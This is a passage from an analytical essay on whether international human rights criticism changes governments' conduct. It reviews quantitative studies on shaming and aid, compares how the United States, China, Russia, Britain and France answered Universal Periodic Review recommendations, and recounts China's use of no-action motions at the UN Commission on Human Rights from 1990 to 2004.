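Each extra source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.055 points in terror and a fall of 0.019 points in political rights violations. Both changes are tiny, and chance could explain either. The pattern was clearer after five years, when each extra source was associated with a rise of 0.206 points in terror and a fall of 0.071 points in violations. UN condemnations, the source most like a peer review, had no detectable effect on either scale when she examined them alone.

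Hafner-Burton offered two explanations for why some governments improve political rights while terror continues. Some find it easier to pass an election law than to control their police and prison guards. Others hold elections to satisfy critics and then terrorise voters to keep power. Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha did this in the 1990s, holding local elections while his forces kept people from the polls. In 1995 his government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners despite pressure from the United States and Europe.

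Nigeria was far from being a great power, so Abacha's defiance counts against the claim that criticism works on weak states. Hafner-Burton names China and Russia among the countries that years of criticism had not visibly changed, but she also names Colombia, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Nigeria.

Her results do not prove that criticism causes terror. Critics may speak up when they see a situation getting worse, and her adjustment for each country's past repression may not capture everything they saw coming. A government might also have used even more terror without the criticism.

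Other researchers found improvements under particular conditions. Amanda Murdie and David Davis, who summarised their study on the website OpenGlobalRights, examined criticism by international human rights groups. Krain's *J'Accuse!* (2012) covers genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents). Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) covers how Latin American governments responded to protests and other challenges after foreign criticism.

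| Study | Cases | Outcome | Result | Condition tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | 145 countries, 1975–2000 | Political terror and political rights | No fall in terror, some signs of better political rights | Democracy and treaty membership |
| Murdie and Davis | About 130 countries, 1992–2004 | Killing, torture and similar abuses | Improvement only when others add pressure | Pressure from third parties and presence of local groups |
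| Krain | Ongoing genocides and politicides, 1976–2008 | Severity of the killing | Less severe after criticism | Source of the criticism |
| Franklin | 873 challenges in seven Latin American countries, 1981–1995 | Repression of later challenges | Less repression for under six months | Economic ties to other countries |

Murdie and Davis studied more than 400 actions that human rights groups had aimed at governments, using Reuters news reports. The groups had no measurable effect by themselves. Governments' conduct improved when other governments, international organisations or individuals abroad joined in, even if the country had no local human rights groups. Local groups also helped, but less.

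This finding gives some support to the sceptics, who doubt that criticism works unless other governments back it. However, the third parties in the study did not need any leverage and could include individuals abroad, who have no aid to withhold. Murdie and Davis attributed the improvements to governments' concern for their reputations. They did not report in their summary whether poor or aided states responded more than others.

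Krain found that criticism from Amnesty International, Western media and the UN Commission all reduced the severity of mass killing, even though governments engaged in genocide might seem the least likely to care about their reputation. Another study, summarised by Peace Science Digest, found that criticism helped only in politicides. In a hypothetical case, one Amnesty report raised the chance that the killing would become less severe from 63% to 66.5%. The researchers could not test their explanation for this. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reviewed the research for its guide *Naming and shaming* and found mixed results on whether criticism helps prevent mass atrocities, and limited evidence on which factors make it effective.

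Franklin's study comes closest to testing whether dependence matters. He found that governments reduced repression after criticism when they had relatively strong economic ties to other countries. But a country can have strong ties without being dependent on them. If a small country sells most of its exports to one large neighbour, both have the tie, but only the small country would be in serious trouble if trade stopped. China trades enormously with its critics, and many of them would also suffer if that trade ended.

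None of Franklin's seven countries was a great power, so his result cannot show how a great power would respond. The effect he found also lasted less than six months. If the effect of a review under the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) were similarly brief, it would fade about four years before the country's next review.

### How to test whether dependence matters

Researchers can test whether criticism works better on dependent states with an interaction term, which lets the effect of criticism vary with the amount of aid a state receives. A simple version of the equation is:

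Repression = a + b × criticism + c × aid + d × (criticism × aid)

Here *b* is the effect of criticism on a state that receives no aid, *d* is how much that effect changes with each extra unit of aid, *c* is the effect of aid without criticism, and *a* is the starting level. Real studies also control for factors such as wealth, war and past repression.

Suppose researchers measure repression from 0 to 8 and aid as a percentage of national income. They estimate, in this invented example, that *b* is 0.1 and *d* is −0.05. The effect of criticism is then 0.1 − 0.05 × aid:

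| Aid as a share of national income | Effect of criticism on repression |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | +0.1 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.4 |

In this example, criticism makes an unaided state slightly more repressive and a heavily aided state noticeably less repressive. If *d* were zero, aid would not change the effect of criticism. If researchers could not distinguish *d* from zero, they would not know whether aid changed that effect.

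Even a convincing estimate of *d* would be weak evidence about great powers. A study of 140 countries over 20 years, for example, would have 2,800 observations, and the five great powers would supply only 100 of them, or under 4%. If 40 of the countries received no aid, including, for simplicity, all five great powers, the estimate for unaided states would rest on 800 observations, of which 700 would come from countries such as Norway and Singapore.

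If criticism reduced repression by 0.8 points in the five great powers and had no effect in the other 35 states without aid, the average effect would be a fall of only 0.1 points, assuming critics targeted all 40 equally often. A reader would conclude that criticism barely works on states without aid, even though it worked well on the great powers. The average could just as easily hide the opposite pattern, in which criticism works on the 35 but has no effect on the great powers.

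The real studies have about the same proportion of great powers. Hafner-Burton's main estimate for terror uses 1,803 observations, of which at most 85 can come from great powers, since her method leaves 17 usable years for each country. Murdie and Davis had roughly 1,300 observations over 13 years, of which at most 65 could come from great powers. The observations for each country are also not fully independent. Twenty years of data on France describe one country with one set of courts and much the same foreign policy, so they provide much less information than data on 20 different countries.

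Hafner-Burton tested whether the effect of criticism depends on democracy and on membership in human rights treaties. In her estimates, criticism from one more source lowered terror by 0.003 points in non-democracies and raised it by 0.121 points in democracies, a difference that chance could explain. This counts against the prediction that open states respond better because their citizens can use foreign criticism. The evidence is weaker for political rights, because most democracies already score well and have little room to improve. States that had joined human rights treaties often did worse on political rights after criticism than states that had not.

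She did not test whether the effect of criticism varied with aid, but she used aid data to address the problem that critics choose their targets. She looked for factors that predict criticism and have no other influence on repression, then estimated the effect of only the criticism those factors predict. For political rights, the factors included US military aid and development aid. With this method, each extra source of criticism was associated with a fall of 0.123 points in violations. This was several times her original estimate, but the result could be due to chance.

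The method assumes that aid affects political rights only by changing how much criticism a country receives. A supporter of the leverage argument would reject that assumption, since donors can use aid to demand reforms without public criticism. We therefore cannot use her estimate to determine whether aid makes governments more responsive.

Weak and powerful states also face different criticism, so comparing them directly is unfair. In 2000 Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns included those on China, Russia, Britain and the United States, although Britain and the United States had low scores for repression. Hafner-Burton cites research showing that Amnesty reports more on powerful countries. Reviewers may also favour the friends of powerful states. From 2002 to 2017, the UN Committee against Torture tended to give more positive reviews to states that voted with the United States in the General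 Assembly. If a great power's friend ignores a review, the reason may be that the reviewers asked for little.

### Does criticism cost a state its aid?

Even if aided states responded better to criticism, this would not prove that they feared losing aid. They might respond better because they have more foreign advisers or more officials who want reform. Fear of losing aid could explain the difference only if donors cut aid after criticism, or if governments at least believed they would.

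Justin Esarey and Jacqueline DeMeritt found nearly the opposite of what the leverage argument predicts, according to Rice University's *Shaming a country for human rights abuse can have varying results*. States that already received a lot of aid tended to receive more after the UN criticised them, while states that received little tended to lose some. Their explanation is that a donor that wants a military base or access to resources keeps paying, while one that gives for humanitarian reasons is more willing to punish abuse.

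On this account, the states that receive the most aid may be the least likely to lose it. The small aid recipient in the earlier invented example complied mainly because its donors might cut its aid. If they need it as an ally and would never do so, its expected loss from ignoring the review falls from 45 to 15. That is less than the 20 it loses by complying, so it ignores the review, as a great power might.

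Total aid, however, is an imperfect measure of dependence. A large ally may receive billions of dollars and still fund most of its own budget, while a tiny state may rely on a much smaller sum to pay its teachers. To test dependence properly, researchers would have to measure aid as a share of national income or government spending, and separate strategic allies from other recipients.

Donors may also respond by changing who receives the money. Adhikari (2021), in *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation*, found that after criticism in the UN Human Rights Council, Western donors sent more aid through international and local non-governmental organisations (NGOs), especially when the media covered the abuses. But they did not reduce direct aid to the government, which Adhikari attributed largely to strategic concerns. Direct aid is also the easiest for a government to spend on other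 things.

Using data from 2004 to 2010, Dietrich and Murdie (2017), in *Human rights shaming through INGOs and foreign aid delivery*, found that when campaign groups criticised a government, donors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, increased the proportion of aid that bypassed it. This held for donors that were minor powers but not for major powers. The governments with the most influence over a recipient therefore seem the least willing to use it.

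A rise in the share of aid that bypasses the government does not by itself show that the government lost money. Suppose a donor gives a country 100, with 80 going to the government and 20 to NGOs. After criticism, the donor could move 20 from the government to NGOs, leaving the government with 60 and raising the bypass share from 20% to 40%. Or it could give NGOs an extra 20 and still give the government 80, raising the share to 33%. Both changes would look like punishment, but only the first would cost the government money. Adhikari's findings fit the second case better. A government might still resent the extra money for NGOs if some of them work with its opponents.

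Multilateral lenders could be a more serious threat. Lebovic and Voeten (2009), in *The Cost of Shame*, noted that governments often lack the incentive to use their own aid to punish violations they disapprove of, and that institutions such as the World Bank could do so instead. A government that wants to keep an ally may find it easier to let a multilateral lender refuse a loan than to cut its own aid. Even if this works on poor borrowers, it gives critics no leverage over the United States, which does not borrow from the World Bank and is its largest shareholder.

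Critics can also put economic pressure on states that take no aid. In *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, Murdie and Dursun Peksen found that activity by human rights groups made economic sanctions against repressive governments more likely. Great powers can be sanctioned too, but the study measured whether governments imposed sanctions, and a government can live under sanctions for years without changing its conduct.

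The leverage argument can plausibly explain why donors seldom cut aid, since a donor does not have to carry out a threat that works. If a donor privately warns a government that it will cut aid unless certain prisoners are freed, and the government frees them, researchers would see improved conduct and unchanged aid, and could wrongly conclude that aid had nothing to do with it. But successful threats cannot easily explain why heavily aided states receive more money after UN criticism, unless donors are rewarding them for changes that the data do not record.

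Esarey and DeMeritt found that donors reacted more strongly to criticism from the UN than to criticism from campaign groups. They could not link campaign groups' criticism to any fall in bilateral aid. If governments changed their conduct mainly because they feared aid cuts, UN criticism should also change it more. But Franklin found that in Latin America, criticism by NGOs, religious groups and foreign governments had more effect than criticism by intergovernmental organisations. The studies cover different countries and periods, so they may not contradict each other. Still, the governments in Franklin's study seem to have responded to something other than the threat that UN criticism poses to aid.

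### What criticism does to public opinion

Criticism can work on a government that needs no foreign money, because that government still has to deal with its own public. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012) argued in *Makers and Shapers* that worsening abuse alone does not reduce the number of people who believe their government respects human rights. People who live far from a prison may not know what happens inside it, but international campaign groups can tell them.

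Criticism works less well if a government can stop its citizens from hearing it, as China can through censorship. Americans can hear foreign criticism freely, but their own journalists and courts may have already told them the facts. A foreign review then adds less information, although people may still care that other countries disapprove.

Foreign disapproval can also make people defend their government. The political scientist Rochelle Terman discussed the risks of public criticism in UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires*. People may take criticism of their government as contempt for their nation, and leaders can use that resentment to win support. Leaders can easily dismiss a rival's criticism as contempt, which matters because the United States and China are each other's most prominent critics.

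The effect of foreign criticism is hard to isolate in ordinary opinion data, because people usually hear the criticism together with news of the abuse. A survey experiment can isolate it by giving everyone the same facts and telling a randomly chosen half that foreign governments had condemned the conduct. If 50% of those not told about the condemnation wanted the policy to change, and 56% of those told did, the condemnation would account for the extra six points. If only 44% of those told wanted change, the criticism would have backfired. Neither result would show that the government would act, since leaders often ignore majorities on issues that decide few people's votes.

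### How far the evidence supports the claim

Franklin's results suggest that economic exposure makes governments more responsive to criticism, at least for a few months in one region. The idea that dependence on aid has the same effect is closer to an assumption. Donors react to criticism, but they often protect the governments they support most, and major powers are less willing than minor ones to bypass a criticised government when giving aid.

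These studies provide even less evidence about the effect of power itself. Many weak states ignored criticism, so weakness alone is not enough to make a government respond. It is still unclear whether great powers respond less than other states, because the studies average a handful of them with more than a hundred other countries. Researchers can learn more about great powers by tracking what each one did after the same review.

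## How the United States, China and Russia answered the same human rights review

All five great powers have answered recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), so researchers can compare their replies individually rather than as part of an average across 140 countries. The replies show more about what each government accepted than about what it did afterwards.

### Acceptance rates

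The latest figures for four of the five countries come from their governments' formal replies, which are addenda to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* for China (2024), Russia (2023), France (2023) and the United States (2021). The UK figures come from a UK Government publication. The 2021 US reply is still the most recent because the United States stayed away from its next review. That reply gives no totals, so the US figures below come from adding up its lists.

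For earlier reviews, UN Geneva (2019) recorded China's 2018 answers, and GICJ, a campaign group in Geneva, reported the numbers China gave for 2013. Britain's 2017 figures are from *The United Kingdom's Third Universal Periodic Review, 2017*, by the UPR Project at Birmingham City University. The world average is from Lane (2026), in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*.

| State | Year of review | Received | Supported | Partly supported | Noted or rejected | Share fully supported |
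|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 2020 | 347 | 175 | 105 | 67 | 50% |
| China | 2013 | 252 | 204 | – | 48 | 81% |
| China | 2018 | 346 | 284 | – | 62 | 82% |
| China | 2024 | 428 | 290 | 8 | 130 | 68% |
| Russia | 2023 | 360 | 167 | 35 | 158 | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 2017 | 234 | 96 | – | 138 | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | 302 | 135 | 55 | 112 | 45% |
| France | 2023 | 355 | 274 | 34 | 47 | 77% |
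| World average | 2017–2022 | 210 | – | – | – | 75% |

Power alone does not explain the refusals. Four of the five governments fall below the world average, but China is only seven points below it and France is slightly above. The type of government explains the pattern no better, since France and Britain are both democracies but are at opposite ends of the range, and China supported a larger share than either Britain or the United States.

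Both explanations fit Britain's record especially poorly. Lane found that Britain accepted 63% of recommendations at its first review in 2008 and 66% at its second, then only 41% in 2017, the lowest rate in the UN's group of Western states. Britain did not become much more powerful or much less democratic in those years, but it did become more reluctant to make treaty commitments, and many of the recommendations it refused were to make them.

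A falling acceptance rate can also mean that reviewers have become more demanding. China received 82 more recommendations in 2024 than in 2018 but accepted only six more, so its rate fell by 14 percentage points.

### How the counting rules change the ranking

The UN allows governments two answers to a recommendation, supporting it or noting it, but governments have added others. In 2024 China "noted" 32 recommendations and "rejected" 98. Its rejection rate was 23% counting only those it labelled rejected. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Chinese Government Rejects Key Human Rights Recommendations in Latest UN Review* (2024), a joint statement by campaign groups, gives a rate of 30% because it also counts the noted ones. The 30% figure is the right one to compare with the 2018 rate of 18%, because the UN recorded all 62 of China's refusals that year as noted.

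Partly accepted recommendations are harder to count. Researchers rely on UPR Info's rules because it keeps the main database. Under its *Methodology Responses to recommendations*, these recommendations have counted as noted since March 2020. Before then, UPR Info split each one into an accepted part and a noted part if the government had made clear which was which. *China* (2024), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), counted partial answers as acceptances. The choice of method changes China's acceptance rate by only two percentage points, but it changes the United States' rate by 30.

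| State, latest reply | Partial answers counted as refusals | Partial answers counted as acceptances |
|---|---:|---:|
| France | 77% | 87% |
| China | 68% | 70% |
| United States | 50% | 81% |
| Russia | 46% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 63% |
| Average of the five | 57% | 71% |

China ranks well above the United States on the first measure but well below it on the second. As a group, the great powers look much less cooperative than other states on the first measure and only slightly less so on the second. Governments care about these rankings. After China's 2018 review, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the country's 82% acceptance rate was "among the highest in major countries".

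Neither count is clearly fairer, because governments mean different things by partial support. The UK Government partly supported a recommendation but explained that it had no plans to ratify the UN convention on migrant workers. France only noted a request to ratify the same convention. The two governments had the same policy, but the more generous count favours the UK. Lane still sees some sense in partial support, since a single recommendation may ask for several things and a state can then accept the ones it is willing to do.

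UN officials also merge identical recommendations when they draw up a state's list. Six countries made the request to France on migrant workers, but it is a single entry in République française's *Annexe à la réponse aux recommandations reçues le 1er mai 2023* (2023). Lane, Yorke and colleagues (2023), in *Briefing*, counted each country's request to Britain separately and arrived at 331 recommendations instead of 302. Counted this way, Britain fully supported 40% of them, not 45%, which suggests that states had repeated the unwelcome requests more often than the welcome ones. Russia complained that most of the 158 recommendations it refused duplicated one another. The world average also counts each country's request separately, so the great powers' own totals probably make them look slightly better by comparison.

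### Security matters and everything else

We can separate the effect of power from the effect of the subject by comparing each state's answers on security with its answers on other matters. The United States grouped 16 of the recommendations it received under "National security", including some on military detention, torture and sexual violence in the armed forces. FIDH counted 57 recommendations to China on Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, where Beijing treats dissent as a threat to the state. Russia grouped 32 under the right to life, liberty and security of person, where it discussed the war in Ukraine. In the next table, "refused" means that the state did not support any part of the recommendation.

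| State and security group | Refused in that group | Refused among all others |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States, national security | 10 of 16 (63%) | 57 of 331 (17%) |
| China, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang | 38 of 57 (67%) | 92 of 371 (25%) |
| Russia, life, liberty and security of person | 26 of 32 (81%) | 132 of 328 (40%) |

The gap is between 41 and 45 points in all three states, although their overall refusal rates differ widely. This looks like good evidence for the argument from security, but the recommendations are grouped only roughly. The American group includes a recommendation on businesses involved in abuses, the Chinese group includes schooling in Tibet, and the Russian group includes human trafficking.

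A more serious difficulty is that the same governments were just as stubborn about some subjects unrelated to defence. One is the death penalty, which a state can abolish without revealing anything to a rival army. The United States answered 33 recommendations by defending its use of the death penalty, refusing 22 of them (67%) and fully supporting none. China refused all 20 of its recommendations on the death penalty and nine of ten on the rights of gay and transgender people. It was more accommodating about Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang than about either of these subjects.

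Russia refused 53 of 69 recommendations on civil and political rights. This group covers its laws on "foreign agents", its label for organisations and people it considers to be under foreign influence. Yet it refused none of the 27 on economic and social rights and only one of 17 on prisons and law enforcement. Many of the refused recommendations would have required a government to give up a policy it had chosen and was still defending, whether or not the policy concerned security, and few governments would do that in response to a 45-second statement by a foreign diplomat.

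The governments' reasons fit this reading better than they fit a fear of exposing secrets. China based only six of its 98 rejections on the right to protect national security, and all six concern the Hong Kong security law. It dismissed 32 recommendations as based on false information and rejected others because they relied on a UN report on Xinjiang, which it called illegal. The United States gave no reason for its ten refusals on national security, although it explained its position on the death penalty.

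Russia rejected every recommendation on Ukraine as irrelevant to the review's principles and objectives, citing the Human Rights Council's founding resolution of 2007. Under the draft of that resolution, reviewers were to take the law of armed conflict into account where it applies, so the objection is weak. Russia replied that its "foreign agents" law contained no unlawful restrictions and that it would be "inappropriate to revise it at this time". It also refused requests to free detainees, saying such requests interfered with its courts.

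Nuclear weapons are a clearer test of a military subject because they are not a matter of ordinary policing. Samoa and Somalia asked France to ratify the treaty banning them, and Vanuatu asked it to sign. France, the most accommodating of the five on almost everything else, noted both requests rather than accepting them. China also noted a recommendation on nuclear disarmament, adding that it understood the aspirations of states without such weapons. Power and security both predict these refusals. A great power that relies on nuclear weapons for its defence was unlikely to give them up at a human rights review.

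### Acceptances that ask for little

The wording of a recommendation strongly affects whether a state accepts it. In *Framing the Picture*, McMahon sorted almost 80,000 recommendations by their verbs. States accepted 88% of those that asked them to continue something, take general action such as "strengthen" or "promote", or share information. They accepted 55% of those that asked them to take a specific action or consider a change. Reviewers often use the mild-sounding "consider" for subjects that a government regards as untouchable, such as the legalisation of same-sex relations.

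The mix of soft and hard recommendations a state receives depends on who its friends are. McMahon found that African and Asian states mostly made softer recommendations, while the largest share of Western states' recommendations were harder. Suppose two governments both accept each type at the average rate, but 70% of the recommendations to the first are soft, compared with 30% of those to the second. The first will accept 78% overall and the second 65%, although they are equally willing to change. The mix could therefore explain much of a 13-point difference between two states. It is unlikely to explain the 32-point difference between France and Britain, which would require one state's recommendations to be almost entirely soft and the other's almost entirely hard.

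According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders, China lobbied other states before its 2024 review and got a number of them to ask bland questions, make vague recommendations and use their speaking time for praise. Some of the recommendations China accepted endorse the conduct that critics object to. Belarus, for instance, urged it to "combat separatism" in Tibet. The group opposes Beijing, but anyone can read the recommendations. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Terman and Erik Voeten found that states are also more likely to accept a recommendation from a strategic partner than a similar one from another state.

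Governments can also accept a recommendation by claiming to have carried it out already. China said it had already carried out 26 of the 290 recommendations it accepted and was carrying out another 19. UPR Info counts all 45 as accepted. Excluding them lowers China's 2024 acceptance rate from 68% to 57%, and the remaining acceptances still include requests to continue existing policies.

China's reply suggests that the label "accepted" can mean little. China accepted one recommendation as already implemented, explaining that its laws protect people who speak out, gather or form groups, and that it handles violations lawfully. It rejected two others with the same explanation, word for word. The acceptance does no more than the rejections for people imprisoned in China over something they wrote.

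Russia and the United States do this as well. According to Lawyers for Lawyers' *HRC 55* (2024), Russia said it had already implemented the recommendations on judicial independence, though it had rejected every one on the rights of lawyers. Amnesty International's *Oral Statement* (2024) said that Russia had accepted only broad recommendations that required no real action. The United States explained that it supported recommendations to do what it was already doing, and that it might never fully achieve some of the ideals it supported, such as an end to discrimination. This explanation was more candid than China's answer, but it has the same effect on the statistics.

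### What happened to repeated recommendations

Recommendations repeated from one review to the next give a better idea of a review's force, because we can check what the government did in between. The United States, for example, has repeatedly been asked to ratify human rights treaties. In 2020, according to the UN Human Rights Council's report on the session (2020), Slovenia asked it to ratify five treaties and protocols that the two previous reviews had already recommended ratifying, including those on discrimination against women, the rights of the child and the rights of people with disabilities. South Africa asked it to ratify everything it had committed to in 2010 and 2015 but not yet ratified.

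The US delegation replied that two thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. The following March, the government supported ratifying the treaties on women and on disability, and backed the goals of the treaty on children. Nothing suggests the government was insincere. But the officials who accept recommendations in Geneva cannot secure the sixty-seven Senate votes needed, and ten years of requests from other governments had given senators no new reason to vote for ratification.

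The US answers also changed between the session in November 2020 and the reply in March 2021, because a new president had taken office. In November a Pentagon official said the United States had no plans to close the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. In March the United States supported two recommendations on the subject and said it was working towards a resolution. By then it had also rejoined the Paris Agreement on climate change and returned to the Human Rights Council. The reviewers' requests had not changed, so these shifts resulted from the election rather than the review. The US rate of 50% therefore reflects the new administration's answers, and the previous one might have had a very different rate for the same recommendations.

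Reviewers of China repeatedly raised freedoms in Hong Kong. Six of the 346 recommendations in 2018 concerned the territory, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2019), and France asked for guarantees of free expression, assembly and association. Beijing imposed the security law in 2020, and internet freedom in Hong Kong deteriorated significantly afterwards, according to FIDH. At the 2024 review, China accepted one recommendation on Hong Kong as already implemented, on the grounds that the security law had restored order and let people enjoy their rights again. Totals of accepted recommendations include this one, so they can overstate the review's success.

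Reviewers also repeated recommendations to Russia. In 2018 Russia told Japan and Togo that joining the convention against enforced disappearance would be "premature" (Russian Federation, 2018). In 2023 it declined 15 of 22 recommendations on its international commitments but promised to keep exploring new commitments. GICJ (2024) pointed out that many of the 2023 recommendations came from earlier reviews, and said the problems had grown worse, notably since the invasion of Ukraine.

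Russia itself documented the deterioration on one subject. When some states asked it to carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, it answered that it had left the court's jurisdiction, did not execute judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022, and had ended its law on paying compensation as of January 2023. Russia had left even though the court, unlike the UPR, could issue binding judgments and order payments.

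Across all states, estimates of how many recommendations governments carry out depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Lane compares two studies of the first round of reviews. UPR Info relied mainly on civil society groups in 165 countries and found that governments had fully or partly carried out 48% of recommendations after about two years. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank, used governments' own reports from 74 countries after about four years and put the figure at 68%. Some of the difference may be real progress in the extra two years, but governments also tend to overrate their own progress.

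Britain is the only great power among the 26 states that sent the UN a voluntary progress report in each of the first three rounds. These reports make Britain easier to check on, though they don't always help much. In its report on the 2017 review, the government responded to a third of the recommendations by writing only that its position remained unchanged. The British Institute of Human Rights, a charity, had earlier assessed most of the recommendations from the 2012 review with the help of 174 organisations. It judged that the government had met 4.5% of them and taken some action on another 42.5%.

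## How China has kept its record off the agenda of UN human rights bodies

China takes part in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), which examines every state in turn, but it has fought much harder against resolutions and debates about China alone. Between 1990 and 2004, the United States and its allies submitted eleven draft resolutions on China's record to the UN Commission on Human Rights, the Human Rights Council's predecessor. The Commission adopted none of them and voted on the content of only one.

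### How a no-action motion works

China's main defence was the no-action motion, a procedural vote that stops a UN body from considering a draft resolution. After the sponsor introduces its draft, another member, often the state under criticism, moves that the body take no decision on it. If more members support the motion than oppose it, the body never votes on the draft. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the motion. In 1994 China's motion passed with only 20 of the 53 votes, because 16 members opposed it and 17 abstained, according to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Situation of human rights in China* (1994).

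A government that supports such a motion can say that dialogue would work better, or that the sponsors have political motives, without having to defend China's record.

China relied on rule 65(2) of the UN Commission on Human Rights' rules of procedure, and its critics said it was misusing the rule. The Commission's *Summary Record of the 65th Meeting* (1997) sets out the dispute. Austria and Britain pointed out that the preceding paragraph concerns two or more proposals on the same question, so they read the rule as a way to drop surplus drafts. Cuba replied that members could use it whenever a majority thought a draft was not the best way to address a problem. The Netherlands, which voted against China, conceded that motions under the rule were not inherently illegal but said they were meant for extraneous issues. China therefore had a reasonable case that its motions were lawful, and the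 stronger objection was to the purpose they served.

### The votes from 1990 to 2004

The figures below for 1990 to 1994 come from *The Fifty-First Session of the UN Commission on Human Rights* (1996), a legal survey. Those for 1999 to 2001 come from statements made in those years by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The US embassy's *U.N. Rights Commission Shelves Motion Criticizing China* (2004) lists the years without a US-backed draft.

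| Year | For the motion | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1990 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| 1991 | No draft | – | – |
| 1992 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| 1993 | 22 | 17 | 12 |
| 1994 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 1995 | Tied, so the motion failed | – | – |
| 1996 | 27 | 20 | 6 |
| 1997 | 27 | 17 | 9 |
| 1998 | No draft | – | – |
| 1999 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| 2000 | 22 | 18 | 12 |
| 2001 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| 2002–2003 | No draft | – | – |
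| 2004 | 28 | 16 | 9 |

The 1995 tie, mentioned in the Central Tibetan Administration's *China Terminates US Resolution on Human Rights* (2004), forced a vote on the draft itself. The mild text expressed concern about reports of violations and about restrictions on political and religious freedom, and called on China to observe international standards. It still lost, by 20 votes to 21 with 12 abstentions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bid in U.N. to Cite China on Human Rights Fails* (1995). Russia had opposed China's motion but then voted against the resolution. If Russia had abstained, the vote would have been 20–20 and the draft would still have failed, so the sponsors needed Russia's support.

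Poland's vote on the motion mattered just as much. Human Rights Watch (1997) wrote in *Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission* that Poland had abstained in 1994, reportedly because China had offered to support its bid for a Security Council seat. China repeated the offer in 1995, but Warsaw's main newspaper revealed the trade and Poland voted against the motion. If Poland had abstained again, the motion would have passed. Domestic pressure influenced one of the governments judging China, but not China itself.

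The Commission's votes on other states on 15 April 2004 are a useful comparison because the same 53 governments voted on seven countries or territories in one afternoon. The results, from the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (2005), are listed as votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject of the draft | No-action motion | Vote on the draft |
|---|---|---|
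| Cuba | None | Adopted, 22–21–10 |
| Turkmenistan | None | Adopted, 25–11–17 |
| North Korea | None | Adopted, 29–8–16 |
| Belarus | Failed, 22–22–9 | Adopted, 23–13–17 |
| Chechnya, in Russia | None | Rejected, 12–23–18 |
| Zimbabwe | Passed, 27–24–2 | No vote |
| China | Passed, 28–16–9 | No vote |

Both great powers escaped, while four of the five weaker states did not. Zimbabwe was the exception because the group of African members proposed the no-action motion on its behalf, so a loyal regional group can protect a weak state too. But eight governments treated China differently from Zimbabwe, whatever they thought of no-action motions in principle. All eight opposed the motion on Zimbabwe, but Argentina, Armenia, Chile, the Dominican Republic, Paraguay, Peru and South Korea abstained on the China motion, and Ukraine voted for it.

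### What each side did between sessions

The sponsors of the resolution on China came closest to success in 1995, when they began lobbying early. In December 1994, three months before the vote, the US national security adviser raised the resolution in Zimbabwe, Gabon and Ethiopia, and the head of the US delegation telephoned Latin American capitals. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, Clinton administration officials deliberately gave the resolution less attention. France tried to arrange for the sponsors to drop the draft in return for concessions, while a $2.1 billion Chinese order for Airbus aircraft was undecided. The European Union (EU) did not join as a sponsor until ten days after the 1996 session had opened.

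China courted members of the Commission all year. In late 1995, two senior Chinese officials between them visited six African members, and all six voted for China's motion the following April. During the 1996 session, China agreed to give Uganda $3.6 million for a national stadium.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not tie particular votes to particular visits or aid packages. China also had other reasons to court these governments, since it wanted trade and was competing with Taiwan for diplomatic recognition. In the 1997 vote, held a month after the report came out, China's efforts may have won over some governments, but they did not do so reliably. Brazil and Chile had both opposed China's motion in 1996. Premier Li Peng visited them that November, when his delegation complained to Brazil about its vote and he announced tariff cuts on Chilean farm goods. In 1997 Brazil abstained,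 but Chile opposed China again. So did South Africa, China's largest trading partner on the continent, which had just dropped Taiwan in favor of Beijing. Mozambique, which had been promised economic and military support, voted for the motion.

European governments moved from public criticism to private talks over the next few years. Denmark introduced the 1997 draft, but Canada declined to sponsor it, saying it would look for other ways to influence China. Nobody submitted a draft in 1998. When the United States and Poland sponsored one in 1999, the EU, Australia and Canada said private dialogue worked better. EU members on the Commission still voted against China's motion in 2004 and urged others to do the same. They probably risked little by voting against China in a group, while sponsoring a draft could endanger contracts.

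The threat of a resolution may have won some concessions. In February 1997, weeks before the session, China said it was giving "positive consideration" to signing the two main UN human rights treaties. It signed the treaty on economic and social rights that October and the one on civil and political rights a year later. It ratified the first in 2001 but had still not ratified the second 25 years after signing it. Private talks were no more clearly successful. In 2004 the US delegate complained that China had not met commitments from a bilateral dialogue in December 2002. Human Rights Watch said in 1999 that conditions in China had noticeably worsened, with a major crackdown on dissent, although as a campaign group it had a stake in public criticism.

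China sent ministers across three continents partly to prevent a resolution that carried no penalties, so it probably expected the criticism to do it some harm. But this shows only that China wanted to avoid embarrassment, not that it would change its conduct to do so, since it could lobby other governments instead.

### China's case against being singled out

China objects that powerful Western states choose whom to criticise and leave themselves out. Its ambassador made this argument most fully in a speech at the 2000 session, which its foreign ministry published as Qiao (2001), *Statement By H.E. Ambassador Qiao Zhonghuai*. Qiao accused the United States of police brutality and racial discrimination and noted that it had not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. He said that if the United States thought resolutions on single countries were the only way to improve human rights,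 it should submit one about itself. He also argued that his motion silenced no one, because delegates had been criticising China throughout the session.

Chinese delegates add that their critics undervalue economic progress. In 2004 they told the Commission that poverty in China had fallen from 250 million people in 1978 to 29 million in 2003. They prefer dialogue between equals to condemnation, and warn other developing countries that those countries could be condemned next.

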